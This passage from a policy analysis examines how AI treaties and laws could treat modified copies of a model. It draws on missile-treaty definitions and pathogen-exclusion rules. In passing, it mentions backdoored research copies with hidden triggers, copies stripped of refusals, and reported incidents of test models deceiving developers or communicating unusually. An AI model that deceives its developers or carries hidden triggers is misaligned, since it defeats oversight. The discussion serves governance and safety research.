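Bloomberg's sources also said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This goes further than the official did in October, because it assumes that a duty to assess risk already applied inside the laboratory. It would fit quite well with the argument that a variant is covered through its parent, because testing an internal version of a marketed model is one source of that model's risk. If the Commission argues this, the case would show whether duties inherited from a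 parent model can override the research exclusions.

### California's duty to consider internal use

SB 53 covers internal copies more directly. Every variant of P is a frontier model under that law whether or not anyone sells it, and the largest developers' published frameworks must address catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or escape from human control. The risk can come from developing or storing a model as well as from using it. An uplift-tuned copy stored on a disk could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law if its theft would make such harm likely enough.

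According to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, these developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. However, the law does not define "internal use" or expressly require assessments. A developer has to make them only if it has committed to them in its own framework.

The state also receives a summary of risks but no list of copies, so a laboratory with thirty stripped copies could send the same summary as a laboratory with one. An accident may not reveal the copies either. According to Inside Global Tech, the reporting duty covers loss of control only where it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

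Some American legislators have tried to regulate models before deployment. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before initial training began, but SB 53 dropped that provision. Huxiu reports that development itself triggers obligations under an Illinois law, although the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin at deployment.

### Replacing the market in a treaty

Treaty drafters could copy the EU's rules on variants almost word for word, but they would have to replace the condition that a model be placed on the market. A government that fears its rival's models is likely to worry most about the ones the rival would never sell. The European Commission also accepts that a developer can supply a model abroad without falling under the EU rules if it unequivocally excludes the model's use in the Union. In a treaty, a similar clause would let a laboratory opt out by keeping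 its best model for itself or its government.

The lifecycle reading would not fill the gap. It can establish that a stripped copy belongs to P, but some other event must first bring P under the agreement. That event has to happen inside the laboratory, so it can only be the start of a training run or the existence of the weights.

The draft treaties regulate training runs and handle research through exemptions. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's online draft lets the agency's Executive Council, by a two-thirds vote, authorise carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, in forms that the agency's director considers safe. A carve-out can permit runs above the draft's overall limit under the agency's supervision, or create a presumption that the agency will approve runs in the reportable range. Neither form appears to remove the duty to report. The EU exclusions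 are much broader because they exempt the research from the rules altogether.

If a carve-out needed ten votes in a council of fifteen, any six members could block it, but no single government would have the veto that Scher and colleagues' draft gives the United States and China. A standing carve-out would spare laboratories from arguing over every experiment, but a large enough bloc could also pass a generous one for its own laboratories.

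### Declaring the copies or exempting them

A strict declaration rule could hinder safety research. To test whether an auditing method finds backdoors, a team needs many backdoored copies with different triggers and different training data. Training each copy of P takes 50 minutes on sixteen chips, but the team might first have to wait 30 days for permission if the rule imposed the same delay that *Article IV* allows for larger runs. Many researchers would presumably make fewer copies or work on small models that the agreement does not cover, and their results might not hold for P.

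Declarations could also expose secrets. The file on an uplift-tuned copy might contain data that teaches hacking and scores showing how capable P can be made, both of which would interest a rival government. *Article IV* partly addresses this by giving the agency's staff supervised, logged access to training data and requiring protection against duplication, but inspectors will still remember what they read.

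Critics of an exemption reply that the label "research" is too easy to claim. A military laboratory that wanted a hacking model could train the uplift-tuned copy on the same data and call the work a capability evaluation. If the exemption removed the duty to declare, inspectors would not know the copy existed. Honest research can also go wrong, as it did in the summer of 2026, and the Commission's independent scientific advisers are concerned that many such incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

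Those incidents are weaker evidence for declarations than they first appear. Huxiu cites an outside investigation which found that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue. Listing the models on a register would not have changed that decision, though a duty to contain test models and to stop training when they behave strangely might have.

The case for treating the backdoored copy lightly is strong. The main danger to others is that the copy is put into service in place of P, by mistake or deliberately. Inspectors can look for this without a list of research copies, by checking that the weights in service match a declared hash. Beyond that, one notice for the whole batch, filed after the work, would be enough. It could state, for example, that there are twenty backdoored copies of P, which cluster they are on, and the date by which they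 will be deleted.

The notice need not reveal the triggers. If the auditors could read them in the register, the experiment would be spoiled. The laboratory could instead file a hash of each trigger joined to a long random string, and reveal both later. Without the random string, someone could guess a short trigger and check it against the hash. Revealing the trigger and the string would prove that the laboratory had recorded that trigger from the start, but it could not rule out an unrecorded one.

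The uplift-tuned copy deserves less trust. It takes five weeks to train on the same chips, so a month's review while the team prepares its data delays the work comparatively little, and a laboratory will make few such copies. The finished copy is also exactly what a dishonest party would want. Its training run is legal under the draft, so it needs no carve-out.

A more realistic test of P might need a carve-out. A team imitating a well-funded attacker could train P on 50 billion tokens, which takes 1.2×10²³ FLOP and exceeds the draft's limit for further training. A carve-out would presumably permit this, although *Article IV* does not mention that limit when it describes what carve-outs can do. Without one, the agreement would forbid the experiment that best shows how dangerous P could become, but would not restrain a thief who had P's weights.

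Drafters could base an exemption for these variants on how the laboratory handles them rather than on their intended use, which nobody can determine from the weights. For example, the laboratory might have to keep the variant on a named cluster with no internet connection and delete it when the tests end. Inspectors can examine the cluster and its connections. Deletion is harder to verify, because someone could have kept another copy of the weights.

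## How earlier agreements told a modified item from a new one

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union were both constantly improving their missiles, and neither would have signed a treaty that banned every improvement. Their negotiators had to agree on how much change made a missile count as new, using measurements that each side could check from a distance.

### The five per cent rule

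SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, let each side modernise its intercontinental ballistic missiles but test and deploy only one new type. The treaty text, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defines a missile as a new type if it differed from those flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages, in whether any stage burned liquid or solid fuel, or by more than 5 per cent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is roughly the combined weight of the reentry vehicles that carry the warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys or other aids for getting past defences.

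Like the EU's one-third criterion, the SALT II rule set its threshold as a percentage of the original. But SALT II measured the finished missile, while the EU measures the compute used to make the change. The SALT II rule also partly resembled the behavioural tests, because throw-weight is close to a measure of what a missile can do.

Under SALT II, small changes counted cumulatively because missiles were always compared with those tested by May 1979. Two successive increases of 4 per cent in length would total 8.2 per cent and make the missile new. The one permitted new type needed its own baseline, but its designers would still be altering it during tests. SALT II therefore set that baseline at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came first. After that, the missile could not differ from the baseline by more than 5 per cent. An AI agreement could similarly let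 a developer alter a model freely at first, then require the developer to name one set of weights as the reference.

### The SS-25 dispute

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile the United States called the SS-24, and told Washington that this was the one new type it was allowed. In early 1983 it began testing another, the SS-25. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), Moscow described the SS-25 as a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s, while Washington called it a prohibited second new type.

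The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the missiles' throw-weight. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. Another press report, *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, says the administration believed the SS-13 had only half the SS-25's throw-weight, which would make the difference 100 per cent. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's.

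Those two errors would have pushed the result in the same direction, so neither had to be enormous. Suppose the true difference was 5 per cent, and the American estimate was 20 per cent too high for the SS-25 and 16 per cent too low for the SS-13. The apparent ratio would then be

1.05 × 1.20 / 0.84 = 1.50

A 5 per cent limit is very hard to apply when both figures are estimates. Even if each estimate were within 3 per cent of the truth, two identical missiles could appear to differ by 6 per cent. This possibility doesn't make the Soviet account likely.

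The Soviet Union would not disclose its missiles' specifications, so American analysts had to work them out by watching test flights and intercepting telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground. Soviet engineers encrypted much of this data, most extensively on the SS-25, according to US officials who spoke to the Washington Post. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, and the officials conceded that whether it did was a judgement call. *SALT Shakers* explains that both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and that negotiating a more specific limit would have revealed what American intelligence could do.

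US intelligence was convinced that the SS-25 had too many improvements to be a modernised SS-13. But Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* called the treaty's definition imprecise and reported that some analysts thought a loophole might allow the missile.

In *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), the Reagan administration found that the Soviet SS-25 missile violated SALT II even if it was an existing type rather than a new one. The treaty prohibited testing an existing type with a single reentry vehicle that weighed less than half the missile's throw-weight, presumably because such a missile would have room for more warheads. Drafters of an AI agreement could similarly make the duties attached to P strict enough that a laboratory would gain little by insisting that a dangerous copy is only P.

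Neither side changed its position. In June 1985 the Soviet news agency Tass denied that a second new type of missile existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. In October Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed that Soviet forces were deploying the missile and called it an "unquestionable violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* reported. By June 1986 he counted 72 of them.

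SALT II referred disputes over whether a missile was new or modified to a commission of the two governments, which had no neutral member to settle them. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the treaty, which it had never ratified. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, he gave Soviet noncompliance as the main reason and listed the second new type of missile among the central violations.

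### How START I redefined a new type

The two governments wrote a different definition into START I, which they signed in July 1991. The table compares the SALT II rule with the one in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex*.

| Characteristic | Change that made a missile new under SALT II | Change that made a missile new under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any | Any |
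| Propellant of any stage | Liquid to solid, or the reverse | Liquid to solid, or the reverse |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5% at the widest point | 5% or more for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, if the first stage's length also changed by 5% or more |

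Under START I, a large increase in throw-weight no longer made a missile new unless its body had also changed in a way that an inspector could measure. This wording looks like a compromise. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* describes throw-weight as the best measure of a weapon's potential, but Soviet negotiators had refused to let it count at all. If the SS-25 had differed from the SS-13 only in throw-weight, it would have been an old type, even with a 50 per cent increase.

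Governments' reasons for calling a missile old or new had also changed. SALT II banned most new types, so the Soviet Union had an incentive to call the SS-25 old. START I assigned each declared type a number of warheads and banned tests with more, so a government might want to call an old missile new to escape those limits. The American commentary on the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, explains that the definition was meant to require significant effort, including engineering and flight tests, before a missile could count as new. Moving an old missile from a silo to a submarine was not enough. START I's definition was therefore closer than SALT II's to a compute threshold, which also measures effort.

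If declared models carried permissions as well as duties, an AI agreement could give laboratories reasons both to pass off new models as old, to keep the permissions, and to pass off old models as new, to escape the duties. A low threshold for counting a modified model as new would prevent the first, and a high threshold would prevent the second. It would be safer to use two thresholds, with a low one for losing the parent model's permissions and a high one for leaving its duties behind.

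START I also had a class between old and new. Its *Agreed Statements*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, defined a missile as a "variant" of its type if one of its dimensions differed by more than 3 per cent from others of that type, but not by enough to make it new. This meaning of "variant" is much narrower than the one used for AI models. The two nuclear rivals that signed the treaty agreed that a new variant would keep its type's status, but that its owner had to notify the other side and exhibit the missile 15 to 30 days later.

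### The data behind the definition

Under START I, each side gave the other the technical characteristics of its missiles, so neither had to rely entirely on estimates. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the parties had to update all their data every six months and report individual changes within five days. Inspectors could measure missiles at exhibitions and make up to 15 visits a year to check the updated data. Either side could still dispute a figure it received, except for the throw-weight of existing missiles, which the two sides agreed in advance and recorded to the nearest 50 kilograms. They had previously disputed this kind of baseline figure for the SS-13.

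Under START I, when a party declared a missile new because of its launch-weight, the other party could have the old and new missiles weighed. The treaty also banned encrypting telemetry, with limited exceptions. For each new type, the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Throw-Weight Protocol* required two test flights announced in advance.

The treaty also exempted prototypes of a new missile from its main limits, but their owner could test no more than 20 of them, could not deploy any launchers for them, and had to keep them away from submarine bases and the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases. Inspectors can check these conditions because they concern numbers and places. An exemption for hazardous research copies could work in much the same way.

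### Applying the missile rules to weights

Much of this procedure would work for model weights. An agreement could fix a baseline for P, record P's test results before any dispute arises, and require notice even of changes too small to make a copy count as a new system. The missile treaties' measurements would be far less useful.

A model's number of layers, number of parameters and file size are its closest equivalents to length and diameter. All four variants of P match P on these, so a rule based on dimensions would not count even the extended copy as new. Yet it would count a harmless compressed copy as new if storing the weights less precisely halved the file size.

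A model's behaviour is the nearest equivalent of a missile's throw-weight, in that it is what the other side most wants to know and the owner can hide it, for instance behind a password. Training compute has no good equivalent among the missile measurements, because an inspector can weigh a missile but cannot tell from a model's weights how much compute was used to train it.

The missile treaties also relied on missiles being scarce. SALT II initially capped each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, and a new missile needed a long series of test flights that the other side could watch. By contrast, sixteen chips could produce 144 separately trained stripped copies of P in the five days that START I allowed for reporting a change. Anyone who has one of these copies can also duplicate it at no cost, so a cap on copies would mean little once one had escaped. It would be better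 for a register to record each distinct set of weights and the places where its holder is allowed to keep it.

### Weakened strains that can come back under control

SALT II's counting rules were closer to plain inheritance than its definition of a new type was. If a country had tested any missile of a type with two or more independently aimed reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as having them. The EU's Code of Practice similarly counts the versions with the fewest safeguards as part of a model. Under SALT II (treaty text from the American Presidency Project), a bomber could be exempt from its type's classification if it had "functionally related observable differences", which were visible features indicating that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 tanker aircraft such features, since a promise to use them only as tankers was not enough.

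The US select agent regulations, which control a list of pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to health, also allow some modified items to be excluded. A strain of a listed pathogen normally falls under the same controls, even if a laboratory has weakened it. Anyone who wants a weakened strain excluded must apply to the government with scientific evidence, and officials grant the exclusion only if they determine that the strain does not pose a severe threat. They have excluded the Sterne strain of anthrax, which is widely used in livestock vaccines. If anyone manipulates an excluded strain in a way that restores or enhances its virulence, the resulting strain is controlled again.

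Under the rule, a strain inherits its parent's status, leaves control when officials are satisfied that it is weak enough, and returns to control if somebody makes it dangerous again. The amount of work involved does not matter, so the rule covers small but dangerous changes that a compute threshold can miss. The government decides whether to exclude a strain, whereas under Hacker and Holweg's consequence scan the modifier judges its own work.

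P's refusals are so easy to remove that they would be a poor reason to exclude its public version from controls, even though that version may resemble a weakened strain and the stripped copy the same strain restored to virulence. There is a better case for excluding models like O'Brien and colleagues' filtered ones, which largely resisted relearning a dangerous subject. An agreement could relax some of its controls for such a model and restore them for any copy that someone trains in the missing subject.

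The return rule depends on somebody knowing that the danger is back, so it would work less well for accidental changes and hidden backdoors.

Pathogens are more like model weights than missiles are, in that they are easy to reproduce. But growing and moving pathogens takes a laboratory and physical transport, while anyone can send weights over the internet. Once somebody publishes a stripped copy of P, putting it back under legal control does little to limit its spread. For models whose weights are still secret, an agreement would therefore need to require notice before a laboratory restores or enhances a dangerous ability, whereas the American rule would apply only afterward.
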